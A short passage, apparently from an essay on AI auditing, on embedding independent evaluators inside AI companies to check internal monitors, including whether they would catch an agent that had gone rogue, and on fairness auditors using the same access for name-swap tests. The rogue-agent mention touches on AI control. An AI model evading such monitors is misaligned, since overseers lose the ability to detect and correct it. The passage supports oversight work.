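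Independent evaluators could get this access by working inside the company. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that such evaluators check whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and whether the monitors can be trusted. They mention a first pilot with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. Both proposals are mainly about safety, but a fairness auditor with the same access could swap the names on loan applications and measure the activations without the weights leaving the company.
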